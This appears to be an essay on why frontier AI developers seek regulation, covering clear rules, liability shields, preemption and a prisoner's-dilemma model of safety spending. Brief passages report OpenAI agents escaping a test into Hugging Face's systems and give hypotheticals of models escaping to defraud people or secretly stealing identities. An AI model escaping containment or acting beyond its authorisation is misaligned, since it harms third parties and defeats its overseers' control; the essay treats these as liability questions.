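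Suppose a law requires "adequate" testing, which the regulator is equally likely to read as 40 days or 60 days. Each day of testing costs $400,000, and each missing day brings a $1 million fine. A company that tests for 50 days faces an average fine of $5 million. It does better to test for 60 days, which costs $4 million more but avoids any fine. It would therefore prefer a definite requirement of 55 days, even though that is stricter than the 50-day average of the two readings. This is the best theoretical support for the idea that a company would accept a tougher rule in exchange for a clearer one, because it doesn't depend on a race, expensive finance or any dislike of risk. Baker and Raskolnikov thought it explained why large, well-advised corporations accept less favourable rules as long as they are clear.

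Their result reverses when a company needs permission in advance from a cautious regulator. Such a regulator rejects borderline proposals along with bad ones, so the company gains if the regulator reads a vague law leniently and is no worse off if it reads the law very strictly. Developers that face fines should therefore ask for clear rules, while those that need a licence might prefer vague ones.

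### Rules, standards and the European code

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished the two types of law by when their content is decided. A legislature or agency decides what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, as when it judges whether a driver's speed was excessive. Rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply, and people trying to obey a standard must pay for advice about what a court will probably decide. Kaplow treated detail as a separate matter, since a rule can be crude and a court can make fine distinctions when it applies a standard.

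Rules are more worthwhile when the same situation arises often. Millions of people drive, so it makes sense to set the speed limit once. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each new model differs from the last, so the case for detailed rules is weaker than in most industries. An agency might spend two years specifying a test that is obsolete by the time it takes effect.

The European Union has tried to combine the two. Its AI Act imposes general duties on providers of general-purpose models, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in much more detail how providers can meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

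The European Commission promised companies that signed the code more legal certainty and less paperwork than those that proved their compliance in other ways. Until official technical standards exist, a provider may rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission said it would focus on checking whether signatories kept to the code, and that other companies might receive more requests for information. It can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code still falls well short of a safe harbour, because following it creates no legal presumption of compliance.

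OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainties and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

The code is unusually good evidence that developers value predictability, because signing it does not bind anyone else. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would gain little by volunteering for extra commitments that Meta could decline. The evidence is limited, though, because the Act already bound all these companies and refusing to sign meant closer attention from the regulator. It shows that most leading developers will accept a detailed interpretation of duties they already have, which is easier than accepting new ones.

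### The carmakers' precedent

American carmakers faced a patchwork of rules in the 1960s, when California began to regulate exhaust fumes. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the industry at first opposed any programme that might raise costs and reduce sales, and called for more research. EBSCO's *Congress Passes the Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act* recounts that a federal report in 1964 concluded air pollution would keep growing without national standards for vehicles. Congress authorised such standards in 1965.

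*Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), by Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian, suggests why the industry came to accept the laws. Environmental groups were then too weak in Washington to have forced them through. Carmakers would have liked no rules, but once California had acted and other states seemed likely to follow, they preferred a single federal standard to a different one in every large market.

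Carmakers did not quite get the single national standard they wanted. According to an encyclopedia entry on the *National Emissions Standards Act (1965)*, the industry objected to letting California keep its own standards and complained that it was difficult to build cars for different markets. The Air Quality Act of 1967 reserved emission standards for the federal government but let California set tougher ones. John Dingell, a Michigan congressman close to the industry, had tried to remove this exception. He succeeded in committee, but the full House restored it by a large margin, according to Stanford University's *California’s vehicle emissions fight continues 50-year struggle*. Twelve other states later aligned their standards with California's.

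The carmakers therefore ended up with two sets of standards, and both kept changing. In 1970 Congress ordered cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from new cars within a few years. A company that gets federal law to replace state laws no longer has to deal with state legislatures, but Congress can then tighten the rules for the whole country at once.

Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, gave a different explanation for the federal environmental laws of that period. He argued that older, heavily developed states were already moving towards regulation and gained an advantage by imposing minimum standards on less developed ones. That may explain much of the law on factories, but it fits cars less well. A federal minimum would have been enough to restrain competing states, but the 1967 Act also stopped every state except California from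 setting stricter standards, which is what the carmakers wanted.

The politics of AI regulation are similar to those of car emissions, since California again acted first and the industry again turned to Washington, but the costs are less similar. A stricter emission standard adds to the cost of every car, and a carmaker may have to build separate versions for separate markets. An AI developer can usually write one safety framework and hire one auditor to satisfy the strictest state, and the other states will mostly accept the result. A patchwork of state laws should therefore hurt AI developers less than it hurt carmakers, as long as the laws resemble one another.

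### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI has argued for uniform rules more explicitly than any other developer. In its June 2026 blueprint, it proposed that Congress enact the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws as federal law and then preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". It called this reverse federalism, because the states write the law first and Congress copies it. OpenAI said the aim was to combine strong safeguards with "regulatory certainty". States could still legislate on other subjects, such as child protection.

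Besides yearly audits and incident reports, the blueprint proposed security requirements for unreleased model weights and a compulsory evaluation of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would carry out the evaluation. The blueprint also opposed blanket safe harbours from liability. A company that accepts these duties in return for uniform rules is behaving much as the theory predicts.

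The proposed evaluation is also designed to be predictable. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could release the model without penalty. A developer would therefore know the longest it would have to wait before launching. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, objected that allowing release after a missed deadline makes the system weakest when the evaluator is busiest, and suggested extending the deadline for a limited time instead. Her alternative would make launch dates less predictable, but not by much if the extension were short.

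In July, while Congress hesitated, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, urged other states to pass laws that mirror the existing three, which would create a national standard in practice (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). He warned against "policy creep" and against states conducting highly technical reviews that federal experts could do better. He also complained that the government was testing models before it had finished the framework for testing them, and wrote that neither "an undefined federal process nor a patchwork" would work.

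His plan shows that a patchwork of conflicting state laws is still mostly a fear about the future. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours and pays for a yearly audit would meet most of what all three states require. The stronger argument for uniform rules is that other states may add requirements that conflict or that no single product can meet. OpenAI can reasonably want to prevent that, but so far it would gain more from stopping future state laws than from replacing the present ones. A limit on future laws would help developers that dislike strict rules as well as those that dislike changing rules.

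Preemption could also make the law less certain. Khan pointed out that Congress can displace state law in a day, while the evaluation methods, trained assessors and definitions that the blueprint relies on would take years to develop. If preemption came first, California would lose a working law before the federal replacement was ready. Congress could avoid this gap by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty takes effect. Khan also expected years of litigation over what counts as the same frontier safety risk. She cited a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

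The blueprint's call for certainty is also in tension with its call for institutions that can update their standards as the technology changes. Khan noted that an agency cannot rewrite binding requirements at will. It must normally publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. This procedure lets companies plan and makes it harder for them to shape the rules in private, but it also slows the adaptation that OpenAI says it wants.

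Others doubt that a federal law would be enforced predictably. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, called the plan a serious starting point but feared that the administration might enforce it "selectively and capriciously", or hardly at all, while the states could no longer step in. He would accept preemption only if it covered a narrow set of matching provisions and the penalties were large enough to compel compliance. The political fight over preemption also creates uncertainty. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The three-year preemption in the draft Great American AI Act would also have expired well within the life of a data centre.

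Anthropic has been much less eager for uniform rules. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, it published a framework that would let the government block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and would tie penalties to a company's global revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as this framework, and wanted any preemption to be "surgical". A developer that cared mainly about predictability would be unlikely to propose that officials decide, model by model, whether it may sell its product, so the wish for one stable set of rules explains OpenAI's position better than Anthropic's.

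### Discretionary power and the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic has reason to fear official discretion. It had allowed the US military to use its Claude models, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, a label that allows the department to exclude a supplier on security grounds. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

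Hegseth issued the designations under two different laws, and courts have ruled differently on them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

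In October the company asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse thought it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

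The Pentagon, like any customer, may refuse terms it dislikes. But an ordinary customer cannot also keep the product out of other companies' work, as the designation did for military contractors. The designation came a week after the demand, which gave Anthropic far less warning than any of the state safety laws did.

Still, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon cannot explain why developers first asked for regulation, because Altman proposed licensing in 2023 and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, both before Hegseth changed the contracts. A uniform safety law would not have protected Anthropic either, because Hegseth's power came from procurement law. The FRONTIER Act's suspension procedure might have prevented the export-control order of June 2026, but the act would still let the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose terms it rejects.

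## The view that developers want protection from lawsuits

Complying with a safety law is more attractive if the law also makes a developer harder to sue. On this view, developers offer to publish reports and pay for audits because they hope legislators will limit their liability in return.

### How a statute can limit liability

The table lists six ways a legislature can protect a company from lawsuits, roughly from weakest to strongest. It also shows how each would affect a negligence suit by the hospitals that lost $400 million in the earlier hacking example.

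| Form of protection | Effect on the hospitals' suit |
|---|---|
| Compliance as evidence of care | The jury hears that the developer obeyed the rules but can still find it negligent |
| Presumption of care | The jury must assume that the developer took reasonable care unless the hospitals prove otherwise |
| Full compliance defence | The suit fails if the developer proves that it obeyed the rules |
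| Higher fault standard | The hospitals must prove recklessness or intent, because carelessness is no longer enough |
| Damages cap | The hospitals can win but cannot collect more than the cap |
| Preemption of state tort claims | The hospitals have no claim under state law |

The order is approximate. A full compliance defence can protect a reckless developer that obeyed the rules, but a higher fault standard would not. A damages cap matters only when the harm exceeds it, so a $1 billion cap would not affect the hospitals.

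A presumption of care protects a company less than it seems to, because anyone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness. It helps mainly when the statute limits how a victim can overcome it. Texas, for example, presumes that a drug's warnings are adequate if the Food and Drug Administration approved them. Patients can overcome that presumption in only a few ways, such as by showing that the company withheld important information from the agency. Michigan gave the makers of approved drugs an almost complete defence in the 1990s, but its legislature voted to repeal it in 2023.

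A safety law without any of these protections can make a developer easier to sue. In many states, courts treat violating a safety statute as negligence in itself. A published safety framework also gives a victim's lawyers a list of promises to compare with what the company did. A developer that cared only about lawsuits should therefore oppose a disclosure law unless it came with some protection.

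### What a shield is worth

A developer's expected yearly payment for a disaster is

*p × q × min(H, W)*

where *p* is the chance that its model causes the disaster that year, *q* is the chance that a court then holds it liable, *H* is the harm and *W* is the company's wealth. The company cannot pay more than it has, so it pays whichever of *H* and *W* is smaller. Most of the protections in the table reduce *q*. A damages cap instead limits the last term.

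As an illustration, take a 1% chance of a disaster that does $50 billion of harm, and a developer worth $30 billion that a court would hold liable half the time. Its expected payment is

*1% × 50% × $30 billion = $150 million*

If a shield cuts the chance of liability to 10%, the expected payment falls to $30 million. The developer could spend anything less than $120 million a year meeting the shield's conditions and still save money, even before counting lower legal fees.

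A shield is worth much less to a small company, which has less to lose. A company with $1 billion of wealth that faced the same risks would expect to pay $5 million a year without the shield and $1 million with it. If the conditions cost $50 million a year to meet, only the large developer would accept them. An optional shield with expensive conditions could therefore favour large developers, even though no company has to accept it.

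The shield also makes safety less profitable. Suppose a testing programme costs $50 million a year and halves the chance of the disaster. It prevents $250 million of expected harm, so its benefit to society exceeds its cost. Without the shield, the programme saves the developer $75 million in expected damages, so the developer pays for it. With the shield, the programme saves only $15 million, so the developer drops it. The public therefore gains from such a bargain only if the shield's conditions require precautions at least as useful as those the shield discourages.

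### Companies that cannot pay

Liability gives too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters, even without a shield. In the example, the developer loses $30 billion whether the harm is $50 billion or $500 billion, so it saves nothing in damages by making the worst case ten times smaller. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that companies unable to pay damages in full take too little care, do too much of the risky activity and have less reason to insure themselves.

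Shavell also found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose that every victim sues successfully when the law allows it, and that a precaution costing $80 million a year would cut the chance of the $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.8%. The precaution prevents $100 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. Under strict liability, it saves the developer only 0.2% of $30 billion, or $60 million, in expected damages, so the developer skips it. Under negligence, a developer that takes every precaution the court requires pays no damages. The precaution then saves it 1% of $30 billion, or $300 million, and would remain worthwhile for the developer until its wealth fell to $8 billion.

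This advantage depends on the court knowing which precautions to require. If a court overlooks one, a developer under a negligence rule has no legal reason to take it. Shavell's result therefore supports combining liability with regulation that identifies the necessary precautions, but not a shield that lowers *q* while leaving the developer to choose its own precautions.

### Nuclear power and vaccines

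Congress has previously limited the liability for dangerous but useful products. In 1957, private insurers would cover a nuclear reactor for at most $60 million, while the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. Companies did not want to build reactors with so little insurance. The Price-Anderson Act required operators of large reactors to buy the private insurance, added $500 million from the government, and capped all parties' combined liability for an accident at $560 million.

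Congress later replaced the government's share with a pool. If an accident exhausts one operator's insurance, every operator in the country has to contribute, which gives operators a financial reason to watch one another. The pool now totals about $16 billion. Insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, according to PPC Land (2026).

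In return for the cap, the public got money set aside in advance and a right to compensation without proving negligence after a serious enough release of radiation. The threshold is so high that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided even Three Mile Island did not meet it. But nobody can run a reactor without a federal licence, so the government had another way to demand precautions.

The vaccine case began with a rise in lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine. Patients filed nine product-liability suits between 1978 and 1981, but by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year, according to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

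The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by vaccines. A person with a listed injury that appears within a set time after vaccination does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it or that the manufacturer was at fault. People must apply to the fund before they sue a manufacturer, and they can refuse its award and go to court. But in *Bruesewitz* the Supreme Court held that the act bars any claim that a manufacturer should have designed its vaccine differently. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion. The public also got a steadier supply of vaccines, and the act requires doctors and manufacturers to report injuries.

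In both cases victims lost some rights to sue but gained an easier way to get compensation. Both products already needed a licence from a federal agency. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Politico that the nuclear model is harder to apply to AI, because scientists know fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents but don't agree on which rules would prevent AI accidents.

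### Certification in exchange for protection

Dean Ball made the most detailed proposal to give developers protection from lawsuits in exchange for oversight. He wanted government to license several private bodies that would set safety standards and audit developers. Developers could choose one of these bodies or stay out of the system. If a developer earned a certificate, victims could not sue it over harm caused by customers who misused its model.

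In the hacking example, a certificate would probably protect the developer from the hospitals' suit, because a criminal gang misused the model. But the protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball also suggested that, for the largest harms, legislators could withdraw the protection or replace it with a presumption of reasonable care.

Ball would keep developers liable for what their models do while under the developers' control. His example was an OpenAI model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding people on the internet. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ball's certificate would not have protected OpenAI from a suit over that attack.

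Private auditors that compete for customers may be tempted to be lenient. Ball's answer was that government could revoke a lax auditor's licence, and every developer that the auditor had certified would then lose its protection. This would deter developers from choosing a lax auditor only if they believed that officials would remove the protection from several leading companies at once.

Ball compared AI with the telephone network, since victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. The comparison is imperfect because a phone company carries whatever its customers say, while a developer can train its model to refuse requests for malicious code and can monitor customers who keep asking. A developer that can easily prevent misuse should have an incentive to do so, and Ball's plan would rely on the auditor to provide most of that incentive.

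California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, had much the same structure. The state's Attorney General would have chosen private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained protection in suits over injury and property damage. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, supported the plan. SB 813 did not become law that year. California did enact SB 53, which contained no comparable protection.

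Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower bargain in June 2025. Her RISE Act would have protected developers from civil suits over mistakes their models made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used them to serve clients. In return, developers would have had to publish technical information about a model's design, behaviour and limits. The act would not have protected reckless developers. The hospitals could still have sued, because the gang was not a professional serving clients. This protection is easier to justify than a general shield, because a doctor can check a model's advice and remains answerable to the patient, while a bystander has no professional in that role.

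### Illinois's SB 3444

In February 2026, Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, which proposed a much broader liability shield. Cutinello, who reported on its hearing for the Daily Line, called it "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill would have protected the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report.

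A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The hospitals' suit could still have gone ahead, because their loss was too small to count as a critical harm and the gang directed the attack.

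Under these thresholds, a developer could have expected to pay less for a worse accident. Suppose a model acting by itself does $900 million of damage and the victims have a 50% chance of proving negligence. The developer expects to pay $450 million. If the damage is $1 billion, the victims have to prove recklessness, and their chance might fall to 10%. The developer then expects to pay $100 million. The shield would also have started at a level of damage where developers' limited wealth already weakens their incentive to take care.

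The conditions were easy to meet. According to PPC Land, the safety protocol had to describe testing, risk thresholds, security and the use of outside experts, but the developer could remove trade secrets from it and did not need an independent audit. The developer could also skip writing a new protocol for a model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated.

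A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already signed the European code of practice, so they might have gained the shield at almost no extra cost. A developer in the earlier calculation would have been willing to pay up to $120 million a year for it.

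Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for the bill. She warned of "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and said that state laws could work if they helped create a consistent national system. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Neither argument is a reason to make victims prove recklessness.

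Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, said that a good transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, that would have required a public safety and child protection plan and made developers liable when their models seriously harmed children. A developer that mainly wanted protection from lawsuits would not have supported a bill that added a new ground for suing it.

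Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in very dangerous activities often have to pay damages regardless of fault, and that intent or recklessness is not the usual test. Intent would be especially hard to prove when a model's behaviour is the immediate cause of the harm. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it gave near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a weak requirement.

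Cunningham told Politico in April that the final version of the bill was very unlikely to include "sweeping liability relief". On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee, according to Illinois General Assembly records. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which has no liability shield.

### OpenAI's changing position

OpenAI had asked for liability protection a year before the Illinois bill. In a submission to the White House on 13 March 2025, the company proposed a partnership in which AI companies could voluntarily share information with the federal government and let it test their models (Lehane, 2025). Participating companies would receive "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security".

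His example of such a regulation was SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The request may therefore have been mostly about avoiding state safety laws, and it didn't clearly cover an ordinary negligence suit. But Lehane also complained of "regulatory uncertainty created by some state-based liability regimes", so he was concerned about liability as well as the work of compliance. Companies would have given up little in return, since they could join or stay out as they liked and the proposal contained no binding safety standard.

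OpenAI's support for SB 3444 in April 2026 fitted this request. Within weeks the company changed course and endorsed SB 315. *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported Lehane's explanation that OpenAI's blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight and that the company had never supported the liability shield.

That explanation is hard to accept in full. The shield was the bill's central provision, OpenAI sent someone to testify for the bill, and a reporter at the hearing described it as OpenAI's initiative. But Niedermeyer's reported arguments were about consistent rules, and the company may have wanted the link to European and federal standards more than the shield. It may also have backed away simply because the shield was unpopular. The Secure AI project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies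 from liability, although wording the question that way encourages people to say no.

In its federal blueprint of 2 June 2026, OpenAI opposed "blanket safe harbors" and said that developers should remain accountable for severe harms. This reverses the approach of SB 3444, which offered protection specifically for severe harms. Because OpenAI opposed "blanket" protection, it could still support a shield with demanding conditions, such as Ball's, without contradicting itself.

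The blueprint's proposal to preempt state laws on the same frontier safety risks could also limit liability. It probably would not preempt general negligence law, but it might preempt a state statute making AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes. A savings clause that preserved both would show that OpenAI wanted uniform safety rules without reduced liability.

OpenAI's record therefore supports the liability explanation for 2025 and early 2026. The explanation fits the company's later positions less well, because SB 315 imposes new duties on developers without protecting them from negligence suits. It is weakest for Anthropic, which supported SB 53 and opposed SB 3444.

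### Is the trade a good one?

Supporters of these trades argue that courts are poorly suited to judging AI safety, because a jury would have to decide, perhaps years later, whether a developer had tested a model enough. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, has argued that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply liability consistently, and that different state rules would hold back innovation and burden smaller developers. With a compliance defence, a developer could learn its duties from a statute or an auditor's standards before releasing the model.

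In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) replied to Frazier that ignorance about the danger of AI is a reason to use liability. Legislators who disagree about the danger cannot agree on the right precautions, but a company that expects to pay for any harm it causes can decide for itself how much care is worthwhile. If the danger proves small, the company pays little.

This reply works much better for strict liability than for negligence, where a court still has to judge the company's conduct. Weil accepted that courts do this narrowly. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have been safer. He expected courts to ask whether an AI developer used established safety techniques, and to ignore whether it should have built such a capable model at all.

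Strict liability would also partly resolve the complaint about unclear and conflicting duties. A company that must pay for any harm it causes does not have to interpret a standard of care, and it faces much the same incentive in every state. A developer that wants clarity could therefore ask for either strict liability or a compliance defence, but it is unlikely to ask for strict liability, because that raises *q* and a compliance defence lowers it.

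Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would make a developer liable for an AI agent's conduct if it would be a tort for a human, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could have foreseen it. In his example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals people's identities. The user did nothing wrong, and under current law the victims may be unable to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken.

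Another argument for limiting liability is that useful products may otherwise never reach the public. Vaccination protects people who never buy the vaccine, so a manufacturer that pays for every injury but earns nothing from those wider benefits may produce too little. Similarly, an AI developer might hesitate to release a model that helps hospitals find their own security flaws. Weil thought the general worry overstated, because AI's promise would give developers strong incentives to invest even if they paid for all the harm. The vaccine act came after two manufacturers had left the market, while frontier developers have continued to release models without a liability shield.

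Liability matters most for victims who are not customers. As Weil pointed out, a dissatisfied customer can switch to another developer. The hospitals in the example had no dealings with the developer and could influence it only through the courts or the legislature. All the shields described here except the RISE Act would mainly affect such outsiders, and none would set up a fund to compensate them.

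Existing law may already encourage developers to copy one another's best safety practices. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND Corporation primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, concluded that tort law poses a significant risk to developers that take inadequate precautions, and that falling behind the industry's leading safety practices could greatly increase a company's liability. It also found considerable uncertainty about how courts would apply the law to AI. A legal defence for developers that comply with fixed rules would reduce that uncertainty, but it would also remove the legal pressure to adopt a better safeguard once a competitor had shown that it worked.

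A trade could still be worthwhile if the regulator updated its requirements quickly, victims had another source of compensation, and reckless companies stayed liable. Ball's plan keeps reckless companies liable and tries to ensure quick updates. SB 3444 met only the condition on reckless companies.

### What Bessent rejected

The Trump administration came out against liability protection on 15 September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that government should not give the AI developers "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". He said the best way to guarantee safety was to make the creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

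Six days later he repeated the charge on CNBC. He said the developers had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world and then asked for a "liability shield", which was "good business for them, bad business for the American people". *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) also reported that he held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

The developers' requests at the time were mostly about antitrust law, which is a different kind of liability. Competitors that agree to slow down their products may be violating it, and their customers can sue for three times their losses. A few days before Bessent testified, Dario Amodei had called on developers to slow down and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI had asked in its June blueprint for legal certainty so that developers could share threat intelligence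 and evaluation methods.

Other requests went further than Amodei's. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption, which would let them coordinate a slowdown. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had tried to put an AI antitrust exemption into the annual defence bill. But even a broad exemption would not stop the hospitals from suing a developer for negligence.

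Bessent therefore used a good argument for tort liability against a request that was mainly about antitrust. His summary of what the developers wanted, a collective slowdown and "a waiver on liability", closely fits the antitrust proposal. His criticism had more basis in the past, since OpenAI had asked for liability protections in 2025 and supported SB 3444, the Illinois liability shield, in April. By September, though, OpenAI had publicly opposed blanket safe harbours, and Anthropic had opposed the Illinois bill since first commenting on it.

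Anthropic's next proposal did include some preemption. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company confirmed in October that it had given members of Congress a draft bill that would displace some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. That limit on blocking models would protect a developer from officials but leave its liability to victims unchanged. The preemption would reduce that liability only if it covered state laws that let victims sue.

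At the end of September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that others misuse (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Two weeks later, Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, described growing support for holding developers liable regardless of fault, but warned that this could discourage open-source models. Stricter liability would make protection from lawsuits more valuable to developers, but would also leave fewer legislators willing to grant it.

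## The view that developers want rules that bind their rivals to the same safety costs

Anthropic opposed the Illinois liability shield and still asked for regulation, so a wish for protection from lawsuits cannot explain its position. Competition is another possible explanation. While a careful developer spends a month testing a model, a rival can release its own. The careful developer may be willing to accept that delay only if its rivals accept it too, and a law can require them to.

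### A game between two developers

Economists call this kind of problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to frontier developers.

Suppose that two developers, A and B, each earn $600 million a year before paying for safety, and that a full safety programme costs $100 million. If only one company cuts its programme, it releases models sooner and takes $200 million of business from the other. Each cut also makes a serious accident more likely. That costs both companies $150 million in expected losses, because customers and Congress would blame the whole industry. Their annual profits, in millions of dollars, are:

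| | B keeps its programme | B cuts its programme |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its programme | A 500, B 500 | A 150, B 650 |
| A cuts its programme | A 650, B 150 | A 300, B 300 |

If B keeps its programme, A earns $650 million by cutting and $500 million by not cutting. If B cuts, A earns $300 million by cutting too and $150 million by not cutting. Whatever B does, A earns $150 million more by cutting, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut, and each earns $300 million instead of the $500 million it would have earned if both had kept their programmes.

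A law changes a developer's best choice if the expected penalty for cutting safety spending exceeds $150 million. If an inspector catches half of all violations, the fine has to be more than $300 million. The three state laws cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is too low to change the choice. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $1 million a day could reach $365 million for a year-long violation, which would be just enough.

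The dilemma arises only in a middle range. Let *c* be the cost of the programme, *b* the business that a company takes by cutting alone, and *d* the loss that each cut imposes on each company. Both companies want a rule that they would otherwise have reason to break when

*c / 2 < d < c + b*

In the example, *d* has to be between $50 million and $300 million. Below that range, both companies would be content to cut their programmes. Above it, each would keep its programme without a law. Managers who care about harm to the public will count some of it in *d*, so a company that cared enough would keep its programme even while it lost customers.

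Two companies that compete for years might also manage without a law. Each could keep its safety programme for as long as the other did, since a company that cut its programme would gain $150 million once and then lose $200 million a year when the other retaliated. But this works only if each can see what the other is doing, and outsiders can't easily see how thoroughly a developer tests its models. It is also harder with five or six companies, some of them in China.

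The case for a rule is strongest when one careless company can cause the disaster everyone fears. If one developer slows down alone and a rival builds the dangerous system anyway, the first has given up its business and prevented very little. A developer can therefore believe that the race is too fast, keep racing, and sincerely ask the government to slow everyone down. Almost any company could use the same reasoning to excuse staying in the race, though, and each company that stays in gives the others another reason to hurry.

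### Three motives for the same request

A developer's leaders may ask for a binding rule to prevent harm to the public. They may also want relief from a cost the company already bears voluntarily, or fear that a competitor's accident will damage the whole industry.

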